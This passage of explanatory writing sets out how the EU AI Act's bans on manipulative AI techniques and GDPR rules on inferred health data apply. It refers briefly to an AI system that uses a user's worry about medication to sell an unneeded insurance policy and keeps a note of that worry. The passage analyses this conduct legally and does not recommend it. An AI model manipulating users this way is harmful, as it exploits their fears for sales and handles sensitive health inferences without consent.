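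The Act's ban on manipulation does cover text. Since February 2025, it has prohibited AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It also prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An unnecessary $20 insurance policy probably wouldn't count as significant harm, and a passing fear of forgetting medication is not one of the listed vulnerabilities. EU consumer law, which prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices, may protect the user better.

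Data protection law is stricter about storing the inference. The General Data Protection Regulation gives special protection to data about health, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection also covers data that reveal sensitive information indirectly. A note that a user worries about their medication suggests they have a medical condition, so a company that wants to keep the note will usually need the user's explicit consent, even if the user never mentioned their health.
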